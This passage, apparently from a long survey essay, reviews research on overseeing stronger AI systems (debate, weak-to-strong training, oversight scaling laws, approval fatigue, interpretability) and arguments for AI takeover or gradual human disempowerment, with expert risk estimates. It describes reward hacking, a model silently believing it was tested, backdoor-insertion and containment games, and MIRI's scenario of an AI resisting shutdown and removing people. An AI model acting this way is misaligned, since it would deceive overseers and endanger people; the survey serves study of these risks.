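For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below about a trillion, which the judge could never count. Bob thinks her number is wrong. Alice must then say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is false. They keep halving the range. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a related result, that the judge's workload needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size therefore adds only a small, fixed amount of judging.

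These proofs assume perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes in the final step. Irving and colleagues presented them only as an analogy. Whether debate works with human judges depends on what the researchers call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They worried that people might favour what they already believed.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to name a false digit in advance; without that rule, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The debaters also could not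 lie about the pixels, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

### What debate did for real judges

Most early experiments with language also gave debaters information the judge lacked, such as a story only they could quote from. In several of these, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. The benefit was smaller and less reliable when judges could see all the evidence. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that part of debate's benefit came from helping judges find evidence rather than evaluate it.

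A 2026 study tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a useful critic and a judge that checks the critic's points seem more important than a long debate.

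Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 people judged questions about unfamiliar science, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

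Debate helped human judges, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

Very weak judges may find an argument between two experts hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones. If the difference holds up, it is a problem for using debate to supervise superintelligence, because people would be very weak judges.

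Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI. The danger in training is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, so its reward goes up while its work gets worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They withheld the correct answers from training and used them only to measure the results.

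The judge remained reliable for much longer with a critic. Without one, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The model reached 74.7% accuracy at its best with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. The added stability matters more than the extra two points because, in a field without known answers, nobody could see when accuracy had peaked and stop the training there.

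At first, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, but that left the critic less room to explain. They tested only mathematics, where it is unusually clear whether an answer is correct.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate and decomposition try to improve the supervisor's judgement. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked how much a strong model could learn from a supervisor whose judgement stayed poor. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code probably already has some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor might only need to draw out this knowledge, without teaching the task. They tested the idea with small models in place of human supervisors:

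1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do.

Their measure was the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

(trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (trained on correct answers − weak supervisor).

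If the supervisor scores 60%, the model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the share of the gap recovered is one half. A model that copied every one of the supervisor's mistakes would also score 60%, so its share would be zero.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded confidence in its own answers when they differed from the supervisor's labels raised this to nearly 80%. In chess, models recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor, larger models recovered a smaller share of the gap.

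Results were weakest on the task closest to real supervision, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques.

The loss term that helped so much on language tasks also reduces the supervisor's influence. It improves results when the strong model is right to disagree with the supervisor, which Burns and colleagues could confirm because they had the correct answers. Someone supervising a superhuman system could not confirm this and would need another reason to trust the system's confidence.

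Burns and colleagues give two more reasons their test may have been too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than the large models in the test copied small models' mistakes. The tested models had also read many human-level answers during earlier training, while superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak supervisor and what the training rewards, so a poor enough supervisor remains a problem however capable the student is.

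### How success falls as the gap widens

None of these experiments shows how oversight would hold up as systems pull further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, the system chess uses. They had AI models play games in which a supervisor tries to catch or contain another model, and rated every model separately in each role. If the overseen system's rating in a game is d points above the supervisor's, the supervisor wins with probability

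1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 200 points gives 24%, and a gap of 400 gives 9%.

A lead in general ability need not produce an equal lead in a particular game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is more intelligent. Engels and colleagues therefore assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, then levels off. The rise can be steeper for supervisors or for the systems they oversee. In their debates, more capable models became better judges without becoming better at misleading the judge. In a game about finding deliberate flaws in computer code, extra ability helped the side inserting the flaws more than the side looking for them.

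They then calculated how much a chain of supervisors could help. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which, if the supervision succeeds, becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of each step's probability.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first supervisor in general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game gives supervisors a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Supervising the final system directly would succeed 24% of the time. A chain of two links would raise this to 58% and four links to 68%, but eight would lower it to 65% because each added link can also fail. Without the supervisors' advantage, direct supervision would succeed about 1% of the time, and a chain would not help.

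For the four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability, using the best number of links for each:

| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
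| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is much less encouraging than it looks. All four estimates fall further when the system is stronger. A supervisor may also have to succeed many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding failure drops to about half after 69 attempts.

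These numbers are rough guides to how oversight might scale, not forecasts for real systems. The models were playing roles, the games were simple, and the calculation treats the links as independent, though in a real chain one bad supervisor might approve another. But a company could choose tasks and safeguards that favour the supervisor far more than these games did.

### People who approve what they have not read

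Many supervisors are people watching AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little guidance and often ask for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. To review an agent properly, they would have to follow its plan, earlier actions and use of other software while doing their own work.

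People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests or that an agent will do exactly what its plan says. When a machine usually does a job, people get less practice at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator has to take over in the rare, difficult cases for which automation has left them least prepared. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that overseeing a machine makes people worse at overseeing it.

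They also fear a feedback loop in which a company treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains the agent on it. Tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly could then teach the agent to write smooth summaries. This would be a plausible form of reward hacking with a person as the judge, but they have not measured whether it happens.

There is extensive, long-standing evidence that people miss a machine's mistakes. Evidence that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them over the long run is newer and more limited, and some of it comes from users describing their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the user is still working out what it is doing.

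Some of the problem seems fixable. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the AI's, look at related actions together, and regularly do the work without the AI's help. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and let those who miss them rest. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Users may also dislike tools that force them to think harder.

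Even fully alert reviewers have limited time. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) models reviewers who can read a fixed number of changes to a program. Suppose they can read 50 a day and catch 80% of the faulty ones they read, and one change in ten is faulty. If an agent makes 50 changes a day, they catch four faults and miss one. If it makes 1,000, they still catch four, but 96 get through.

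Gholinejad, who is promoting a tool for this problem, did not measure the problem in real projects, and the model leaves out AI reviewers, which could read far more than people can. But the arithmetic applies even if the agent is no cleverer than its reviewers. Gholinejad proposes that people check the decisions and rules a program must respect, which are fewer and change less often, and let machines check each change against them. People would then have to make sure the rules were right and up to date.

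Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly divide oversight into fast and slow. A radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, while someone else looks for patterns in the errors over several weeks and has the system retrained. Slow oversight does not require anyone to keep up with every decision, but it comes too late for the first patients. It therefore meets Wiener's demand, that understanding keep step with performance, only where harm builds up slowly. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to do so.

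The EU's AI Act nonetheless requires people to oversee high-risk systems, although lawmakers have postponed this requirement until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the oversight rules a poor fit for agents, because companies build agents to work mostly without people.

### Looking inside the model

Supervisors would depend less on a system's output if they could see what was happening inside it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read this text for signs of trouble, but the text is becoming less informative. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6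 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey, a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

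Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that they can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to would be a big step, but a supervisor would still need to know what billions of neurons were doing together when the model made a particular decision.

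Anthropic has had more success translating internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The better the second copy does, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

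The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the pattern, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

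## 2019 to 2026: the arguments that falling behind ends in extinction or lost control

People who cannot check or stop a more capable system depend on what it aims to do. There are two main arguments that this would end badly. In one, a superintelligent system with the wrong goals suddenly takes control and everyone dies. In the other, people lose their influence over years or decades, without any system seizing control, because economies and governments stop needing them. This happens even if every AI does what its owner asks.

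### The argument for sudden loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, made the best-known case for sudden loss in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might survive by a miracle, and so might humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is far more likely to use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process.

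MIRI's essay *The Problem* begins its step-by-step argument with the claim that AI will not stop at human level. The width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains, but engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year.

The next claim is that an AI that can complete long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but when an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. An AI that treated every obstacle this way would also resist being switched off or given new goals.

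MIRI then argues that these goals will probably be wrong. Training rewards behaviour, and developers have no reliable way to give a system a particular goal or to confirm that it has that goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who ate well, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat well only until they invented junk food. Tests would not show whether a system has the right goals, because a system too weak to take over has good reason to behave well whatever its goals. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power.

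An AI with the wrong goals would have reasons to remove people. People use land, energy and materials that it could use, and they might build a rival. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The last step is that a superintelligence could do this, because it would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. The steps depend on different things:

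| Step | Depends on people being slower or less able | Depends on misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| AI goes far beyond human level | Yes | No |
| It pursues goals persistently | No | No |
| Its goals are wrong | Partly | Yes |
| It has reasons to remove people | No | Yes |
| It is able to remove them | Yes | No |

The third step depends partly on ability because MIRI expects people to have only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals. It also expects training on human ratings to fail at that level. This step would be much weaker if any scalable oversight method worked well enough on stronger systems.

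### Whether it would trade, and how fast it could act

An AI might do better by trading with people than by removing them. Economists have long known that someone who is worse at every task can still free a stronger partner for more valuable work. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading. If someone produces $10 worth of goods a day and needs $8 to live, a trading partner can gain at most $2 a day. If an AI could use that person's land and energy to produce $100 a day, it would gain far more by taking them, unless taking them was very expensive.

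MIRI gives the example of horses, which people stopped needing for work after the invention of the car. Horses became much less common but did not die out, because people like them. The example supports the claim that those who are no longer useful depend on the goodwill of the powerful, but it is weaker support for the claim that they will die out.

To show that an AI could win a conflict, MIRI asks readers to picture at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. MIRI accepts that running experiments would slow these scientists down, but thinks they would need fewer experiments and would plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. It also expects them to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which they could build and test much faster than large machines.

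Small machines also matter to the claim that everyone would die. MIRI suggests that machinery able to copy itself could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. Machines running on nuclear power, for example, would need about 600 times as much energy as people use now to add a tenth to that heat. That is a little over nine doublings, which would take about three months if the machines doubled their energy use every ten days. Bacteria can multiply much faster than that, but no industry has ever grown that fast, so this version of the argument depends on a technology that nobody yet knows how to build.

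MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If all five steps have to hold, each needs a probability of about 98%, given the ones before it, for the total to reach 90%. At 80% each, the total is 33%. MIRI defends this estimate by arguing that many paths lead to the same result, because most possible goals would be bad for people and an AI could prepare many takeover plans, only one of which has to work. This supports high probabilities for the later steps, but it assumes that no weaker system attempts a takeover too early and gives people a warning they act on.

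### Gorillas, babies and presidents

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared people with gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans, and gorillas now have little say in whether they survive. The comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will. But AI companies can train their systems, test them and choose their goals, which gorillas could not do with the first humans, though the companies may not do these things well enough.

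Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, claims more generally that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, writing in Information Age, thinks Hinton is broadly right but offers two counterexamples: babies control their parents, and American presidents are not smarter than all the citizens they govern.

A baby controls its parents only in the sense that they get up when it cries. It can't stop them from moving to another country, and it does well because they care about it. The example shows that someone with no real power can be safe if the powerful have the right aims. That supports the case for alignment, but not the idea that people could overrule a superintelligence that did not care about them.

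Presidents overrule people who know more than they do, so authority does not have to go to the cleverest person. A president can ignore or dismiss a nuclear physicist, ask another for a second opinion, and rely on the police and the courts if the first refuses to leave the laboratory. As with Rost's central banks, though, presidents can do this because the gap in ability is modest, so their example offers little reassurance about a superintelligence.

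Russell has also compared the world to a larger chessboard on which machines will eventually make better moves than people. But in chess, both sides start with the same pieces. An engine can start without a knight and still beat one of the world's best players, but with only a king, it would lose to any competent amateur who had a queen. People start with all the land, factories and armies, while an AI starts with whatever access they give it. Nobody knows how much intelligence an AI would need to overcome that disadvantage, which companies are reducing by connecting AI systems to more of the economy.

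### Grace's objections

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts several of these steps without rejecting the whole argument. She points out that a system can work towards a goal without using every possible means. A robot could tidy a house reliably by following a great many simple rules, and would not tend to seek power so that it could tidy more. Customers might prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unexpected ways.

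Grace wrote before ChatGPT was released, and imagined that demand might be mostly for systems that turn one input into one output. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so there is clearly demand for more persistence than that. It is still uncertain how much more, because a business loses money if its agent breaks the law to meet a sales target.

Her second objection is that an AI trained on many examples of human behaviour might learn goals close enough to human values, especially since people's values already differ. She compares this to drawing faces. An AI trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a person drawing from memory may. One reader replied that anyone can see when a generated face is wrong, but nobody can see values directly, and people often act against their own. Grace accepts that learning human values closely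 would not help if a system only pretended to share them.

She then questions whether intelligence brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can buy drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from knowledge that many people built up and shared. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. An AI slightly cleverer than any individual should therefore not be able to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

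This is a good objection to the idea that a single system could take over as soon as it passed human level, but it does not apply to a superintelligence that outperforms large organisations, or to millions of copies working together. Grace herself says that AI systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could take over. The outcome then depends on how long people have between the first system to pass human level and systems powerful enough to take over.

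Grace also thinks that seizing power is usually a poor way to get what one wants. She writes that ruling the universe would slightly improve her chances of finding good romance, but would take far too much effort. A capable AI would need less effort than she would, but nobody has shown that it would need so little that seizing power would be the best plan for most goals.

Her last objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations, which can do things no individual can and pursue goals that differ from humanity's. They cause harm, but few people expect them to kill everyone. The natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and who think no faster than other people. Grace answers that the argument about AI then has to rely on those differences explicitly. She concludes that extinction or a similar disaster is a reasonable concern, but does not see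 how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

### The argument for gradual loss

If corporations are fairly safe because they consist of people, they may become less safe as AI replaces those people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence this way without any AI seizing power.

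People influence society through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because society cannot run without them. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues fear that both kinds of influence will weaken once AI can do people's work.

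Competition makes it hard for any one company to refuse to let AI approve decisions. Suppose two firms are improving the same product, and each round of improvement takes 10 days of work plus 20 decisions that must be made one after another. At the first firm, a manager takes a day to approve each decision, so a round takes 30 days. At the second, an AI approves each decision in a second, so a round takes about 10 days.

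| | Human approval | AI approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one round | 30 days | 10 days and 20 seconds |
| Rounds completed in a year | 12 | 36 |
| Costs after a year, if each round cuts them by 1% | 89% of the original | 70% of the original |

After a year the second firm's costs are about 21% lower. The first firm can afford its managers only if they prevent mistakes worth more than that, or if customers will pay extra for human approval. It could also have a manager approve one decision in each round and leave the other 19 to an AI. It would then complete 33 rounds, and its rival's costs would be only about 3% lower. Competition may therefore leave some room for human judgement, but in this example the firm keeps that room by handing 95% of the decisions to an AI.

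A law requiring human approval in both firms would remove the pressure they put on each other, but not the pressure from firms in other countries. The government that would have to pass such a law may also be growing less dependent on its citizens. If most of its revenue comes from taxing AI companies and machines do most of the policing, it has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. Something similar has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government does not necessarily stop serving people when it no longer needs their work.

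Culture is the third area. People have always written the books, told the jokes and spread the ideas that shape what other people want. AI could come to produce most of this material, including arguments for giving AI more authority. Kulveit and colleagues think that a loss of human influence in one area could worsen the loss in the others. People who lose their wages also lose some political influence, and a government that listens to them less is less likely to protect their income.

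The process may begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people working with AI. If those teams outperform other workers, and the people in them let the AI's values replace their own, economically important work could move away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

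David Duvenaud, who wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit, gave a historical comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. This shows that owning almost everything at the start does not guarantee influence later. But English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many of his own subjects supported. In all these cases, the people who gained power were human and still needed farmers and soldiers.

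### Replies to the gradual argument

If AI systems do what people want, it is not obvious why people would end up powerless. They could own shares in the companies that replaced their labour, and have AI advisers invest for them and warn them when they were losing influence. This would help people with savings, but many have little or none. Everyone would also depend more on the state to enforce property rights, because people who lost their investments could no longer fall back on a wage, as workers can today.

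Good advice does not remove the competition between the two firms either. The first firm's managers may foresee the outcome clearly and still have to speed up their approvals. To avoid this, they would need an agreement with their rivals, which AI advisers might help them reach. The people who control the most successful AI companies would have the least reason to sign it. If AI remains obedient, then, one likely danger is that a few owners become extremely powerful while everyone else loses influence.

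*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could make better decisions, so refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. The essay also questions why people could not deal with problems as they appeared. They probably could while their money and votes still gave them influence, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if people wait until most of that influence is gone.

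The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse and never lead people to resist. He expects strikes, political movements and conflict between countries, some of it caused only by the expectation of powerful AI. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity" when it comes before the technical one.

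Public reaction in September 2026 fits that prediction. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Resistance makes a quiet decline less likely, but people could still lose their influence. Groups that expect to lose a struggle over AI might start a war, or rush to build stronger systems before their opponents do.

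### Subjugation and extinction

Under subjugation, people would survive but be ruled by a power that does not serve them and that they cannot remove. The ruler could be an AI or a few humans with obedient AI. Subjugation is a harsher form of disempowerment than being looked after well by machines. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine that people might survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

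An AI that cared nothing for people would have most reason to subjugate them if it took power before robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, because it would still need human workers. Once robots could do that work, people would survive only if the AI cared about them a little or thought removing them wasn't worth the trouble. Human dictators, by contrast, usually want subjects. In the past they also needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused to obey, and AI could remove that limit on their power.

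Extinction is harder to bring about than subjugation, and it is permanent, whereas subjugated people might still be freed if their rulers quarrelled or changed their aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible failures published in October (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), therefore treats the two outcomes separately and distinguishes both from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. People live in many places and very different conditions, so even a global disaster might leave survivors who could adapt and rebuild.

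Sienicki and Sienicki want any argument that a catastrophe would lead to extinction to explain each stage. An AI has to cause serious effects, these have to spread, attempts to stop them have to fail, and then survival and recovery have to fail. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. If an AI broke into a power company's computers, that would show that the first stage is possible, but it would be little evidence about whether farmers on remote islands would die.

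They describe the danger that people fall behind as a gap between two quantities:

G = C(AI) − C(control),

where C(AI) stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C(control) for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and stop them. If C(AI) rises from 10 to 30 while C(control) rises from 20 to 35, the gap has widened from −10 to −5, but control is still sufficient. The reverse can also happen, since a gap that never changes may have been dangerous all along. Nobody has a unit in which to measure either quantity, so the formula can't predict anything. It does show why faster progress in AI than in safety is not by itself proof of a coming disaster.

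By this standard, MIRI's argument covers the stages leading to extinction, but the last stages rely on untested assumptions about very fast technology. The gradual argument needs fewer new inventions because it extends pressures that companies and governments already face. It makes a stronger case for permanent disempowerment than for extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could follow, since people need a large share of the world's resources and would no longer be able to defend that share.

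### How likely people think it is

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability, but many others do. The largest survey asked 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, which is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. The answers also depended on wording. When a question in the same survey named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%, even though a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause.

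A 2022 forecasting tournament included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it higher. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within months or a few years, so their skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. They also gave their estimates before AI's rapid progress over the next four years.

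In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He was concerned about future systems and described the risk from existing models as "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). Semafor reported that Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

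Paul Christiano, who helped develop both amplification and debate, gave a figure for a much shorter period. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

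| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Hinton | December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| MIRI's research leaders | 2025 | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | None given | Above 90% |
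| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Closer to 10% than 1% |

These figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, but it covers only extinction, while a takeover in Christiano's sense could leave people alive. Some people have also given different estimates at different times. Hinton said in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%, then eight months later gave the range of 10% to 20%.

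Christiano said that if developers do not slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and the risk of a takeover is significantly more than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that people would lose control more than 30% of the time when it arrives that soon. He also thinks that no current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve.

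None of these estimates comes from a tested model or from counting similar cases, because there are none. Hubinger and Christiano know far more than most people about how AI companies train and test their systems, but neither has a record of predicting takeovers. Christiano's estimate covers the shortest period, and part of it can be checked by November 2027, when people will know whether superintelligence arrived within the year. A year without a takeover would be much weaker evidence about whether he should have answered 10% or 1%, since that is the likely result either way.

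## 2017 to 2026: good futures for people who have fallen behind

Most people who put a number on the risk of extinction think survival is more likely, but survivors could live in very different ways. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises for the Future of Life Institute. They are easiest to compare by asking who holds power and how people fare:

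| Who holds power | People live well | People live, but at a price | People die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | Benevolent dictator, protector god | Zookeeper | Conquerors, descendants |
| People, except that an AI blocks any rival AI | | Gatekeeper | |
| Many different owners or citizens | Libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia | | |
| People who control a confined AI | Enslaved god, if they use it well | Enslaved god, if they use it badly | |
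| People without superintelligence | | 1984, reversion | Self-destruction |

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people are glad of it. The AI divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, so someone could spend a week studying physics in one and a weekend at parties in another. In the protector god scenario, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it helps only in ways that leave people feeling in control. In the zookeeper scenario, the AI keeps some people alive, but they feel like zoo animals. People have fallen equally far behind in all three futures, which differ only because the AI has different aims.

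In the two utopias, people live peacefully alongside cyborgs and uploads (human minds copied into computers), either because everyone respects property rights or because nobody owns property and everyone receives an income. In the libertarian utopia, which is based on property rights, landowners could lease a little of their land to far more productive machines and live on the rent, but people without property might starve.

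In two of the futures, people avoid superintelligence but give up a lot to do so. In "1984" a surveillance state bans the research, and in "reversion" people return to a life like that of the Amish. Tegmark included self-destruction because people could also wipe themselves out without AI. Some optimists use this risk to argue for building superintelligence. Among the podcast guests whose reasoning Koçak and colleagues mapped, five argued that superintelligence could save humanity from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

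### A century of biology in a decade

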